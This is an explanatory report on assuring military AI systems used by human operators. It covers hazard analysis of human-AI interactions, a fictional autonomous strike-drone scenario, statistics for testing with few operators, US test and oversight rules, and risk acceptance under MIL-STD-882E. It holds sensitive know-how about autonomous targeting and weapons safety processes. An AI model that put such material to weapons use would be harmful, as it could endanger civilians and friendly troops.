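According to a presentation from INCOSE, the international society for systems engineers, STPA can find dangerous situations in which nothing has broken down, while a component list can turn up breakdowns that endanger nobody. Both STPA and several older methods can find dangers that start with a broken part.

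If Hawley's account of the loss of the F/A-18 in 2003 is right, an STPA team could have written down the unsafe command in advance, in the third step: the centre orders launchers to ready while a battery in automatic mode is tracking a supposed missile. In the fourth step, the team would have asked why an officer might give this order. Crews who worked under the standby rule were well placed to say what people usually meant by "ready" and whether an officer at the centre could see which mode a battery was in.

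According to *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), analysts examining an operator's part in an unsafe command commonly look for three kinds of cause: missing, late or unclear feedback; a mistaken idea of how the system behaves; and faulty procedures or instructions. Operators can describe all three from experience. Timing deserves particular attention when AI is involved, because badly timed commands may be especially hard to overcome when the AI acts faster than the person controlling it (*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, 2025).

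### A method for the points where people and AI meet

*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) proposes a narrower method for analysing the exchanges between a person and an AI system. Engineers use "left shifting" to mean doing work earlier in a project. The three work for Synoptix, a British company, and intend the method to supplement human factors and safety engineering.

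The analyst first draws an activity diagram, with one lane for the person and another for the machine. Each lane contains a decision loop with four stages: observe, orient, decide and act. The loops may run at very different speeds. Next, the analyst marks every point where an action in one lane becomes something to observe in the other, such as a recommendation that appears on a screen. The analyst then applies a generic list of failures to each of these points and rewords each failure to fit the system being studied. Finally, the analyst traces each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

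Two sets of questions help to identify the generic failures. One concerns whether the person means to use the output as the designer intended. If not, the analyst considers misuse, abuse and disuse. Misuse includes following a recommendation without understanding it, and disuse includes ignoring one out of habit. Larwood and colleagues give no example of abuse, but it would presumably include deliberately using the system for a purpose the designer had ruled out.

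The other set concerns the machine's behaviour. The examples in this table are invented and apply the questions to the lorry-labelling software.

| Property | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How likely is an acceptable output for a given kind of input? | The software mislabels more civilian lorries in snow than in summer |
| Bias | Do the unacceptable outputs follow a pattern? | Most of the mislabelled lorries have tarpaulins |
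| Variability | Does the same input always produce the same output? | One image gets different labels on two runs |
| Stability | Can a small change in the input greatly change the output? | A label flips when the camera moves slightly |
| Uncertainty | How does the system handle and report confidence? | A blurred lorry gets as firm a label as a sharp one |
| Robustness | Does performance decline gently at the edge of the operating limits? | Accuracy collapses when light snow turns heavy |

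Larwood and colleagues illustrate the method with an imaginary AI system that advises air traffic controllers on the order of landings. The example was inspired by a real incident in December 2023, when a controller with a complex, heavy workload missed a chance to give an earlier landing to an aircraft that had declared a fuel emergency. In the example, an aircraft asks to make an unplanned landing. The controller and the AI each work out where to fit it in, and the controller chooses between their own plan and the AI's recommendation.

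The analysis focuses on the moment when the controller receives the recommendation. One generic failure is unstable output, which here means that the recommended order keeps changing. Another is output that the controller can't understand at all or can't work out in time. Larwood and colleagues trace the effects of an incomprehensible recommendation and find that it cancels the benefit of having the AI. If this happens repeatedly, controllers may start to ignore the system or accept its recommendations without understanding them. They also trace the failure back to two possible causes: unusual data at the edge of the operating limits, and a recommended order that changes with small changes in the input.

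The suggested safeguards include a warning when the system nears its operating limits, a safety margin around those limits, clearer displays, training to calibrate trust, and monitoring for unusual patterns in how operators accept or reject advice. The warning may be hard to build because the system has to detect that it is near its limits. Larwood and colleagues also acknowledge that confirming a system's operating limits is an open research problem.

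The five-step method is a proposal with an invented example and no reported trial. The analyst asks the questions, and none of the steps requires an operator to take part. Operators would be most useful when the analyst draws the diagram, because official procedures may leave out shortcuts and side conversations, and when the analyst rewords the failures and traces their effects.

### The drone that finishes the attack alone

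The European Defence Agency has published a fictional scenario that suits this method. A drone operator must help stop enemy armoured personnel carriers. She sits several kilometres behind the front, wearing a display that makes it hard to see her surroundings. A teammate watches the same video and looks out for enemy drones. Her drone carries an explosive charge. Because jamming often cuts the control signal, it also has an autonomous mode that tracks a vehicle and steers the final approach. She is using it in the field for the third time.

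The AI cannot tell friend from foe, since both sides use similar equipment and the drone has limited processing power. The operator therefore wants to be certain the autonomous mode is off while she flies over her own troops. When the enemy vehicles appear, they are moving fast and raising dust, which may confuse the AI. But a colleague has just attacked manually and lost the signal on the final approach, so the operator switches to autonomous mode. She confirms the target after her teammate has checked that it is still far from friendly forces. The video cuts out several hundred metres short of the target. Her teammate, who has a feed from another drone high above, tells her the vehicle has been hit.

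To apply the five steps, an analyst would draw one lane each for the operator, the drone and the teammate. Before the signal is lost, the operator receives video, a tracking display and the current mode from the drone, and sends it steering commands and confirmations. After the loss, nothing passes between them. The teammate can still see the vehicle but has no way to stop the drone. Even before considering component failures, the analyst can see from the diagram that nobody can then abort the attack, which is the most serious feature of the design.

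The table below illustrates the method by applying it to the scenario. Neither Larwood and colleagues nor the Agency published the table, and nobody has tested the safeguards.

| Failure | Cause | Effect | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The autonomous mode is on over friendly troops | Unclear mode display, or a mistaken confirmation under stress | If the signal fails, the drone may attack its own side | The teammate must confirm that the drone has passed the last friendly position before the mode will start |
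| The drone loses its target and picks another vehicle | Dust, speed and limited processing power | It may hit friendly troops or civilians, and nobody can abort | The drone never seeks a new target after the signal is lost, and commanders ban the mode when others are within reach |
| The operator misjudges the drone's chance of success | The display gives no estimate of tracking quality | She uses the mode in conditions it can't handle, or avoids it when it would work | Show tracking quality, and train with recordings of dusty approaches |
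| The operator doesn't know what the drone did | Signal loss ends the video | She wastes a second drone or wrongly assumes a hit | A second observer reports through a separate link |

In the second row, the operator can no longer correct a change of target once the signal has gone, so the safeguard has to be in place before the flight. The Agency calls this a "human-before-the-loop" approach, in which people settle the rules of engagement and the drone's recovery actions in advance. The Agency also warns that an operator whose drone kills friendly troops may suffer lasting trauma, made worse by not knowing what the system was doing.

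STPA's question about timing adds a hazard that analysts could easily overlook when using the six machine properties. The operator may confirm the target correctly, but too early. If friendly troops move towards it after the signal is lost, her confirmation is out of date and she can't withdraw it. Larwood and colleagues list time-dependency among the further sets of questions analysts could develop.

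Flying manually is not necessarily safer than using the autonomous mode. The colleague who flew manually also lost control near the target, and a missed attack could leave the enemy free to advance. The analysis has to compare both choices under the same jamming.

### What operators know that engineers may not

Operators know how several ordinary difficulties combine. An engineer might try to protect friendly troops with a lock that keeps the autonomous mode off until satellite navigation shows the drone is past them. An operator could point out that jamming may disrupt satellite navigation too. The lock could then fail on the flights that need the autonomous mode, or stop the drone from working at all. The table therefore uses a teammate's confirmation instead, but an operator might object to that too if the teammate is busy watching the sky.

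Operators also know which questions a manual leaves unanswered. The Agency says that operators need to understand whether, when the AI loses its target, the drone will look for the same vehicle again or for a different one. If the developer can't answer that, the interviewers have already found a hazard. Operators can also explain what they do when a warning sounds too often, which steps they skip in a hurry, and how they would interpret an ambiguous order. Engineers can observe some of this in a trial, but by then a change is likely to cost more.

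### Where operators' judgement is weak

Personal experience is a poor guide to rare events. Suppose a drone attacks the wrong vehicle once in every 1,000 flights, and each flight is independent. An operator with 100 flights has about a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) of never having seen this. Even among ten such operators, there is a 37% chance that none has. Operators can describe how such an accident might unfold, but analysts should take its frequency from tests and incident records where these exist. A worst-case exercise can help people think beyond their own experience. In AI Knowledge Tree's *AI-Driven Command Decisions and Battlefield Recommendations*, a training case about a decision-support system, the team imagines a commander who orders a strike on advice based on flawed data about civilian movements. The team therefore proposes that the system flag the limits of its data and require further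 checks before it recommends a strike.

AI can also fail in ways that operators have never seen. Operators used to working with human analysts may expect a machine to struggle with the images people find difficult, and may not think to ask whether a tiny change to an image could change the label the machine gives it. Operators should therefore see real failures from the developer's tests and go through the six machine properties, with an engineer there to answer questions. They should describe their own concerns first, as in the MITRE protocol. The cadet experiment suggested that general lessons about AI may not be enough.

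A junior operator may hesitate to call a system dangerous in front of the officer who championed it. Individual interviews with a facilitator from outside the chain of command should help. The factory team worked mostly in individual and small meetings because they were easier to schedule, but this arrangement would also let junior operators speak without senior officers present. Leveson and Thomas advise organisations to consider whether people need anonymity to report concerns, though anonymity offers little protection if only three people have flown the drone. Reporting a concern may achieve nothing if nobody has to respond, as happened when Hawley warned the army about Patriot's automatic mode in 1992. Each concern should go into a hazard log with a written answer and the name of the person who gave it.

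Finally, operators have little time. In the Agency's scenario, the next drone is ready to fly before the operator can reflect on the last attack. Analysts can save them time by drafting the diagrams from manuals and recordings, perhaps with help from a language model, and asking operators only to correct them. Analysts can also reuse earlier work, as Leveson and Thomas note that hazards are often similar within an industry, and the MOD keeps a library of past AI projects for its teams to consult. The factory analysis took roughly 300 person-hours, of which the two group meetings took less than 50, so a thorough analysis need not require weeks of meetings with every expert.

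### Does participation find more hazards?

There is a good argument that involving operators helps to find what could go wrong, but there seems to be no direct comparison of analyses done with and without them. The published comparisons are between methods. Leveson and Thomas report that in all the evaluations they know of, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) found every cause that older methods found, plus many more. In some cases, only STPA identified the cause of a real accident that the analysts had not heard about. *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (2024), Kopeikin's doctoral thesis at MIT, extends STPA to teams that share or hand over control. Kopeikin applied the extended method to crewed and uncrewed aircraft working together and found causes that an earlier analysis of the same system had missed.

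These results favour looking at interactions as well as components, but they come from people who developed the methods, and Leveson also supervised Kopeikin's thesis. The handbook's claim about speed needs particular caution. It says users report that STPA takes a hundredth to a thousandth of the time older methods take, but acknowledges that there is little carefully collected data. Taken literally, this means an older method would have needed 30,000 to 300,000 person-hours for the factory analysis. More importantly, none of these comparisons isolates what operators contributed.

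A fair test would give the same system, method and number of hours to two teams that differ only in whether they include operators. Judges who did not know which team wrote each list would remove duplicates and rate the severity of each hazard, since a longer list may just contain more trivial hazards. The organisers could choose a system whose accidents they know about and check which team anticipated them. The operators would have to be unaware of those accidents, so they might need to come from another country's forces. At the factory team's pace, one comparison would take about 600 person-hours, and an army would need several comparisons before it could generalise.

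## How can people and AI be tested together when operators are few?

A test with a few dozen operators can reveal mistakes that a human-machine team makes often, but it can't show that a dangerous mistake is very rare. Armed forces can get more from such a test by running the algorithm alone on very many cases and saving their operators for questions that only tests with people can answer. Simulators, deliberately difficult cases and repeated small tests also help, although each distorts the results in its own way.

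A developer can run target recognition software on 30,000 recorded images overnight, but tests with people don't scale up this way. Helmer and colleagues noted at the Seoul summit that for most systems one might "at best get tens of test participants". Participants need training on a new system before they can test it, and their units want them back afterwards.

### What a test without failures proves

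A human-machine team that lets no dangerous error through in 30 trials could still have a true failure rate, f, well above zero. The chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when f is about 3/n. Statisticians therefore use 3/n as a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For 30 trials without a failure, the bound is about 10%, and one failure would raise it to about 15%. Lowering the bound to one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 trials without a failure.

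Even these figures flatter the test, because they assume that the trials are independent. One person brings the same eyesight, habits and training to every trial, so their results tend to resemble one another. Statisticians allow for this with a correction called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of trials per operator and ρ is the within-person correlation, which is 0 if one person's results are no more alike than those of different people and 1 if each person gets the same result every time. Dividing the total number of trials by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent trials.

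Suppose 20 operators do 30 trials each and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 3.9, so the 600 trials provide about as much information as 154 independent trials. If none ends in failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is near 2%. For an operator who handles 200 labels an hour, a 2% failure rate would mean four dangerous errors an hour. The table compares this test with two alternatives, also assuming a ρ of 0.1 and no failures.

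| Operators | Trials each | Total trials | Worth in independent trials | Upper bound on failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 600 | 154 | about 2% |
| 20 | 300 | 6,000 | 194 | about 1.5% |
| 60 | 10 | 600 | 316 | about 1% |

Recruiting more operators helps far more than giving the same operators more trials. If the correlation between trials by the same operator is 0.1, 20 operators can never provide more information than 20/0.1 = 200 independent trials, however many trials each completes.

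This is a rough illustration. Nobody knows ρ in advance, and testers can't estimate it from a test without failures, so they have to use a value from similar tests. If ρ were 0.3, the bound for 20 operators with 30 trials each would be nearly 5%. Tests of the algorithm alone have a similar problem, since 30,000 video frames from 40 drone flights provide much less information than 30,000 unrelated images.

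### Too few errors to learn from

Testers also want to know what share of the AI's errors operators correct (c in the team formula) and what share of its correct outputs they override (o). In a realistic test of a 95% accurate system, 20 operators with 30 trials each see only about 30 wrong outputs between them. If they correct 21 of these, the estimate of c is 70%, with a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. The same result could come from operators who miss 13% of the system's errors or from operators who miss 47%.

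Comparing two systems takes even more people. The two imaginary teams used earlier to illustrate the formula succeeded 94.1% and 96.1% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, testers would need about 1,800 independent trials of each system. At 30 trials per person and a correlation of 0.1, that means nearly 240 operators per system. Testers would need fewer operators if the same people used both systems, because differences between individuals would partly cancel out. But operators might then carry habits from one system to the other, so half should start with each system.

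Even a much larger sample can leave a wide margin of error. The West Point experiment had 236 cadets, and few armies could assemble that many trained operators of one new system. With about two trials per cadet, the upper end of the experiment's confidence interval for following wrong advice was still nearly three times the lower end.

### What testers can measure

A count of failures gives testers little information about why a team failed or whether it came close to failing. They therefore combine several measures, each of which can mislead on its own.

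| Measure | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | How well operators protect against the AI's mistakes | Whether they would catch subtler errors than those in the test |
| Correct outputs overridden | What distrust costs the team | Whether the display gave operators good reason for doubt |
| Decision time | Whether operators have time to check at the expected pace | Whether a quick answer reflects skill or a rubber stamp |
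| Workload | Whether operators have attention to spare | Whether the task feels easy because they have stopped checking |
| Situation awareness | Whether operators know what is happening and what may happen next | Whether they would act on what they know |
| Match of trust to reliability | Whether operators rely on the system less where it performs worse | Whether they reject the right outputs |

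The most direct measures are how often operators catch errors and override outputs, but testers can only calculate these if they know the right answer for every case. That is easier with recorded images than in a live exercise, where perhaps nobody knows for certain what was behind a hedge.

Testers usually measure workload with a questionnaire. In a common one, NASA's Task Load Index, people rate six things, including mental demand, time pressure and frustration. To measure situation awareness, testers can freeze a simulation, blank the screens and ask operators where the nearest friendly unit is. The interruption may make people more alert for the rest of the session. At the Seoul session, Kate Conroy of Queensland University of Technology mentioned eye tracking as a more objective measure, but said such traditional methods need adapting for AI systems that people must keep evaluating in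 service. Eye tracking can't show whether an operator who looked at a warning understood it.

The match between trust and reliability is the easiest measure to misread. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time and an operator accepts 90% of its outputs. The two figures match, but the operator may be rejecting outputs at random. They would then catch only 10% of the errors and reject 10% of the correct outputs, so the team would succeed 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), compared with 90% for the AI alone. Testers should therefore compare trust and reliability separately for different conditions, such as snow and summer daylight, and look at which outputs people rejected.

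### Getting more from each operator

In the most efficient design, testers measure the AI's accuracy on thousands of cases without operators, and use operators only to measure c and o. They can then show operators a higher proportion of wrong outputs than they would see in service. If a third of the 600 trials contain an AI error, the margin of error for c shrinks from about 17 percentage points to about 9. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time in service and c is 70%, then 0.05 × 0.30 = 1.5% of outputs are wrong and get past the operator. With the uncertainty about c, the range is roughly 1% to 2%.

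Operators who see an error in every third output soon stop trusting the system. They may then check more carefully than they would after weeks with a system that is nearly always right, so this design would overestimate c. Testers can instead hide one wrong output near the end of a long run of correct ones. This is closer to conditions in service, but each operator can be surprised only once, so 20 operators supply only 20 observations. If 12 of them catch the error, the true rate could be anywhere from 36% to 81%. An army might reasonably use both designs, the first for precision and the second to check whether the first overestimates c.

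Deliberately hard cases are more common in the test than in service, so testers have to weight the results by how often each condition occurs in service. In the invented lorry case, the team missed 0.4 wrong labels per 100 civilian lorries in summer and 5 per 100 in snow. If half of the test takes place in snow, the raw average is 2.7 per 100. If snow covers the ground on only a tenth of real missions, the weighted average is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.86 per 100. The risk owner should see the results for both conditions as well as the average, because the weighted average is far below the rate in snow.

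Simulators make all of these designs cheaper and safer. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out the US Department of Defense's rules for operational tests of AI, in which testers judge how well a system works under realistic conditions. It calls for "live, virtual, constructive" simulation, a mixture of real people with real equipment, real people with simulated equipment, and simulated people with simulated equipment. These simulations can recreate rare and dangerous conditions and let testers explore how the system fails without hurting anyone. They can also give every operator the same case, which no live exercise can. But people in a simulator know that nobody will die, and they expect something to go wrong because they are in a test.

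For that reason, a staged programme should end outside the laboratory. In the lorry case, the army could first run the software on its whole image library to find the conditions in which it does badly. Twenty operators could then label images from those conditions at ordinary desks, where testers can easily measure c and o. A smaller group could repeat the task in a simulator at the end of a night shift, with radio traffic and impatient staff officers. Finally, one complete team could use the system in a field exercise. A single exercise provides almost no statistical evidence, but it may reveal that operators pass labels to the planning staff by voice and leave out the confidence score. Testers can use the results of each stage to plan the next, and the army can still change the software after the early stages.

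### Testing again after a change

A test result applies to one version of the software, one display and one kind of setting. Michael Boardman of Britain's Dstl told the Seoul session that testing must be repeated whenever the context of use or the operating environment changes, and that this may have to be done quickly and in the theatre of operations. The US manual requires programmes to identify which measures they will need to re-evaluate as sensors, data and threats change, and to have a monitoring plan that can prompt further tests once the system is in service.

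Repeating the full operator test after every software update would take too much of the operators' time. A quicker and sensible first step is to run the old and new versions on the same images and show operators mainly the cases in which the outputs differ. But this can miss a change in the operators themselves. Over months they learn which kinds of label to doubt, and that knowledge becomes misleading if an update fixes those labels and breaks others. Some operators should therefore also use the new version on a mixture of ordinary cases.

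Test cases also become less useful once developers or operators have seen them. The US manual requires an independent set of test data that developers never see, because they might otherwise tune the software to it. A crew that has already seen the snow-covered lorry will recognise it next time, so an army needs new images or new operators for each retest.

### Can simulated operators replace real ones?

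Computer models of operators would remove the shortage if they were good enough. A modelled operator might take a set time to read a label, miss more errors as its simulated shift goes on and trust the system more after each correct output. An army could run such a model through a million missions in conditions that the army could never stage.

However, running the model a million times adds no new observations of real operators. If the army fitted it to 20 operators, the results still depend on what those 20 people did, and any error in the model recurs in every run. A match with the data used to build the model is very weak evidence that it is accurate. To validate it, testers would have to use it to predict how a different group of operators will behave in conditions it has not covered, such as a night shift in snow, then run the trial and compare.

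Helmer judged in 2024 that effective modelling and simulation is highly desirable but "not currently achievable in any validated manner". The US manual, published three months later, requires testers to validate their simulations, focusing specifically on how faithfully these represent the system's performance and its environment. But even an accurate simulation of a drone may reveal nothing about the person flying it, and the manual doesn't explain how to show that a simulated operator gets tired or overrules a correct label as a real one would.

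Unvalidated models are still useful for planning. If errors in a model climb steeply above 60 labels an hour, testers can use their limited time with operators to test rates of 50, 60 and 70. The assurance case should rely on what the real operators did.

### What has improved since the Seoul session

Speakers at the Seoul session mainly described gaps. Helmer said that testing traditionally comes late in development, when changes are hard to make, and that nobody had demonstrated how to overcome the small number of cases people can run. The speakers also called for standards and metrics that treat people as part of the system. Manoj Harjani of Singapore's RSIS expected political obstacles, both between countries that argue about who wrote a standard and between rival interests within an armed force.

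The organisers also asked the audience, only a fifth of whom worked mainly in testing, what human-centred testing is. Most agreed that it means testing a system with operators, in its intended setting, before use. But more people disagreed than agreed that it involves measuring human performance with the system. This is odd, because nobody can tell how well a team performs without measuring the people in it. Some may have taken "human performance" to mean grading individuals. Operators may also worry about being graded, so an army would be wise to keep their test scores out of promotion decisions.

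The US manual fills part of the gap in standards. Every test strategy must now include a plan for evaluating the human-machine team. Testers have to consider how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it goes outside its expected performance limits, and whether they can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. The manual also calls for cognitive and physiological assessments of operators. Some of its definitions are less helpful. For example, it defines workload as how much work the system can handle rather than the strain on the operator. It also sets no minimum number of operators, so a programme could test a handful, report no margin of error and still comply.

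The manual also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which software learns from labelled examples. The department planned to extend it when test procedures for the excluded methods matured. According to War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude, a generative model, to help produce and prioritise targets during Operation Epic Fury. Generated text is harder to score than a label, which is either right or wrong. A paragraph can contain one wrong sentence among ten, so even counting the errors an operator caught requires judgement. Conroy had asked for new standards for such general-purpose systems.

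Other gaps have closed more slowly. In February 2025 the Department of Defense issued its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* for tests during development, before operational testing. But *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* (Singh and Szajnfarber, 2025) still described a field that tests the technical product and neglects how it works with its operators. A working group with military experience is drafting a general standard, according to the *Proposed Standard* page of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES). The standard is meant to cover classes of human-AI error, operating limits and testing across the life cycle, but the group describes its work so far as an initial outline.

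Late testing also persists in US policy. In December 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, made 13 recommendations on weapons testing. GAO wanted the Defense Department to involve testers in acquisition strategies, test in repeated rounds and get continuing input from users. The department agreed with seven recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. GAO records that in March 2026 the department was still planning the policy revision that would meet the first recommendation.

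### Who checks the tests?

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) wrote the US manual. Congress created the office in 1983 to oversee weapons tests independently of the services that buy the weapons. For programmes on its oversight list, it also reviews requests to depart from the manual.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office to a maximum of 30 civilian posts. His memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), said that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of weapons. The tables in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026, about half the original number. Critics in Congress use a higher starting figure than GAO, with a letter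 from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) giving 126 posts before the cut.

The number of programmes on the oversight list fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some of this reduction was harmless, because some programmes had been cancelled or merged (Breaking Defense, *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*, 2026). The office removed others because it decided they no longer needed oversight.

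GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but left the office less able to oversee the programmes that remained. Staff told the auditors they had been given more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped. Lack of expertise matters particularly for human-machine teams, because someone overseeing an unfamiliar kind of weapon will find it harder to notice that a test used only expert operators or easy cases.

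Many new systems avoid this scrutiny. In February 2026 the office's oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 efforts in the "middle tier" of acquisition, a fast route that skips some of the usual steps, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Staff feared that the services could use such routes to avoid operational tests. According to War on the Rocks, a January 2026 strategy created a board that can waive test requirements not set by law. The board could presumably waive many of the manual's rules on human-machine teams, because they are department policy. The strategy also gave the department 30 days from release to adopt the most advanced AI models, which would leave little time to train operators on a new model, let alone test them with it.

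The Pentagon's AI office, which issues guidance on testing AI, is also short of staff. Its Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten posts as of February 2026 (Military Times, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, 2026). Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the other seven during a restructuring. The office has since changed its name, and experts have urged it to publish as much as it used to (Vincent, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, 2026).

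Outsiders have lost information about weapons tests as well. By 31 July 2026 the test office's unclassified annual reports were no longer on its website, and Senator Warren's office asked the department in its letter to restore them. Without published results, researchers and allied forces cannot learn how many operators took part in a test or how many errors those operators missed.

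## Who accepts the remaining risk, and what say do operators have?

Senior officials accept the risk that remains in a military AI system, and they don't need agreement from the operators themselves. In the United States, a command that represents the users must agree before anyone accepts a risk in the top two of four levels. British project teams must involve users in design and testing, but don't need their agreement to accept a risk. In both countries, a more junior official can accept a risk if it is estimated to be lower, and the estimate is often based on the assumption that operators will catch the system's mistakes.

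### The American risk matrix

The US armed forces grade safety risks with the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012), a standard for both hardware and software. It deals with "mishaps", which are events that cause unintended death, injury or damage. Assessors give each possible mishap a severity and a probability, and this matrix turns the pair into a risk level:

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
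|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Any mishap that could kill someone is classed as catastrophic, as is one that costs $10 million or more. One death and a hundred deaths fall into the same column, so a fatal strike on a lorry gets the same severity rating as a fatal strike on a school. A risk of death stays at medium or higher unless the programme eliminates the hazard, and training and warnings don't count as elimination.

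In the invented lorry case, one wrong label per 100 civilian lorries still got past the operators after the army's improvements. Suppose the second source and the strike planners miss one in 1,000 of those errors, so the army attacks one civilian lorry in every 100,000. A unit that watches 5,000 civilian lorries each winter should then expect 0.05 wrongful attacks a winter, or 0.5 over ten winters, which means about a 39% chance of at least one in that decade.

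The standard describes each probability level twice, once for a single item and once for a whole fleet. For one unit's software, a 39% chance best fits "remote", which means unlikely but possible during the item's life, so the risk is serious. If ten units use the software, the army should expect five wrongful attacks. A mishap that will occur several times in a fleet is "occasional", which makes the risk high and means a more senior official has to sign for the same software.

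The assumption that planners miss only one in 1,000 matters even more. To support it, the army would need about 3,000 independent trials without a failure. Programmes must document the numerical definitions of probability they use, so a reviewer can at least see which ones the assessors chose.

These tables date from 2012 and appear to still be in force. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) lists the edits in Change 1, which the department issued in September 2023. The edits include a definition of civilian harm and a reference to requirements for reducing it, but no changes to the risk or software tables. A working group had considered 31 outside standards as replacements and found only one worth a full evaluation. The group rejected it, partly because it did not require anyone to approve a risk before people were exposed to it.

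DeLuca and Vega reported in *MIL-STD-882E* (October 2024) that the group had found 62 gaps in the standard. A new edition, 882F, would follow only if the group recommended one and a departmental council approved it. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), lists Change 1 as the current version. In May 2026, the Department of the Air Force's supplement to its safety rules, *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), still referred to the 882E risk levels.

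### Who signs in the United States?

Forbes (2015) quotes the acquisition instruction of January 2015, which matched each risk level to an official. The programme manager could accept low and medium risks. Serious risks went to a programme executive officer, who oversees a group of projects, and high risks went to the head of acquisition for the service concerned. Change 1 refers to the department's whole series of acquisition instructions, so the department can change who accepts each level of risk without revising the standard.

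All three officials work on the procurement side. The programme manager is also accountable for cost, schedule and performance, all of which may suffer if somebody refuses to accept a risk. But the user representative must take part throughout the system's life and formally agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk.

The Department of Defense standard defines the user representative as a command or agency at the same level as the official who accepts the risk. This seniority is useful because a sergeant would find it hard to refuse a general. However, the person who speaks for the operators may not have watched a drone feed for years, and the standard's rules on acceptance don't require them to consult current operators. A programme must record hazards, safeguards and acceptances in a tracking system, but the minimum contents don't include operators' objections. In the lorry case,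 a warning about night shifts would reach the signatories only if somebody chose to write it down and pass it on.

Medium risks don't need the representative's formal agreement. A risk of death rated "improbable" counts as medium, so under the 2015 instruction a programme manager could accept it alone.

The procurement signature also covers only part of the risk. Procurement officials traditionally deal with risks from the equipment, while commanders deal with risks from how their units use it. DSIAC's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI based Mission Software Applications* (2024), a webinar from a US defence information centre, describes a shift from these separate risks to a composite one, which requires changes to hazard analysis. The snow problem is composite because it comes from both the training images and the weather in which a commander flies the drone. If procurement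 officials and commanders sign separately, each may assume that the other has dealt with it.

### How an assumed operator lowers the checking

Engineers can estimate how often a part will break from past failures, but most software is too specific to its task for that. The standard therefore bases the checking of software on how severe a mishap could be and how much control the software has. This table shows the rules for a mishap that could kill:

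| Control category | What the software does | What the programme must analyse | Risk level if this work is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hardware, with no chance to detect and stop a mishap | Requirements, architecture, design and code | High |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware but leaves time for independent safeguards, or shows information on which an operator must act immediately | Requirements, architecture, design and code | High |
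| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards for each hazardous condition | Requirements, architecture and design | Serious |
| 4. Influential | Informs operators' decisions, but no operator has to act to avoid a mishap | Requirements and architecture | Medium |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over safety and provides no safety information | Nothing | None |

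Categories 1 to 4 also require safety testing, which must be in-depth for a mishap that could kill.

The manager of the lorry project could argue for category 3, because the operator, the second source and the planners all check the software's labels. The developer would then not have to analyse the code. A bolder manager might argue that the software only informs people and belongs in category 4, so the developer could skip the design analysis too. If the developer then didn't finish the remaining work, the gap would count as a medium risk, which the manager could accept without the user representative's formal agreement. In category 2, the same gap would be a high risk, and the head of acquisition would have to accept it with the representative's formal agreement.

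Category 4, as worded, should not apply to this software. It covers "safety-related" information, a term the standard reserves for marginal or negligible harm, and a label that can lead to a death is "safety-critical". But the standard's table also gives a required level of checking for category 4 software that could contribute to a death, so the manager could cite the table in support of choosing category 4.

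Suppose the manager chooses category 3 on the assumption that operators catch 90% of wrong labels and a second source catches 90% of the rest, so that only one wrong label in 100 gets past both. In snow, however, tired operators caught only half. The second source may be a report by somebody who watched the same drone video, and may catch only a fifth of what the operators missed. In that case, 40% of wrong labels would get through (0.5 × 0.8), 40 times the assumed share. The safeguards would not be independent, so the software would not qualify for category 3, and the army would face a higher risk with a less thorough analysis of the software.

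A cautious programme would classify the software as if nobody could correct it, and change the category only after tests with operators. The standard partly supports this approach. It ranks safeguards from most to least effective, starting with a design that removes the hazard and ending with signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. Programmes should avoid relying on that last group alone when a mishap could kill. Asking an operator to spot wrong labels is a procedure backed by training, so it belongs in the last group.

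### The senior review of autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons face a further check under Directive 3000.09. According to DeLuca and Vega, its policy is that commanders and operators keep judgement over the use of force. The January 2023 version requires senior defence officials to review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. It exempts some weapons that operators supervise, including those that defend ships and bases against attacks that come too fast for a person to respond to each one. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

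The lorry software would probably not need this review, because it labels vehicles and leaves people to select targets, but a wrong label could still lead to deaths. Decision-support software therefore depends more on the ordinary safety process, in which an assumption about operators can reduce the amount of checking and lower the rank of the person who signs off the risk.

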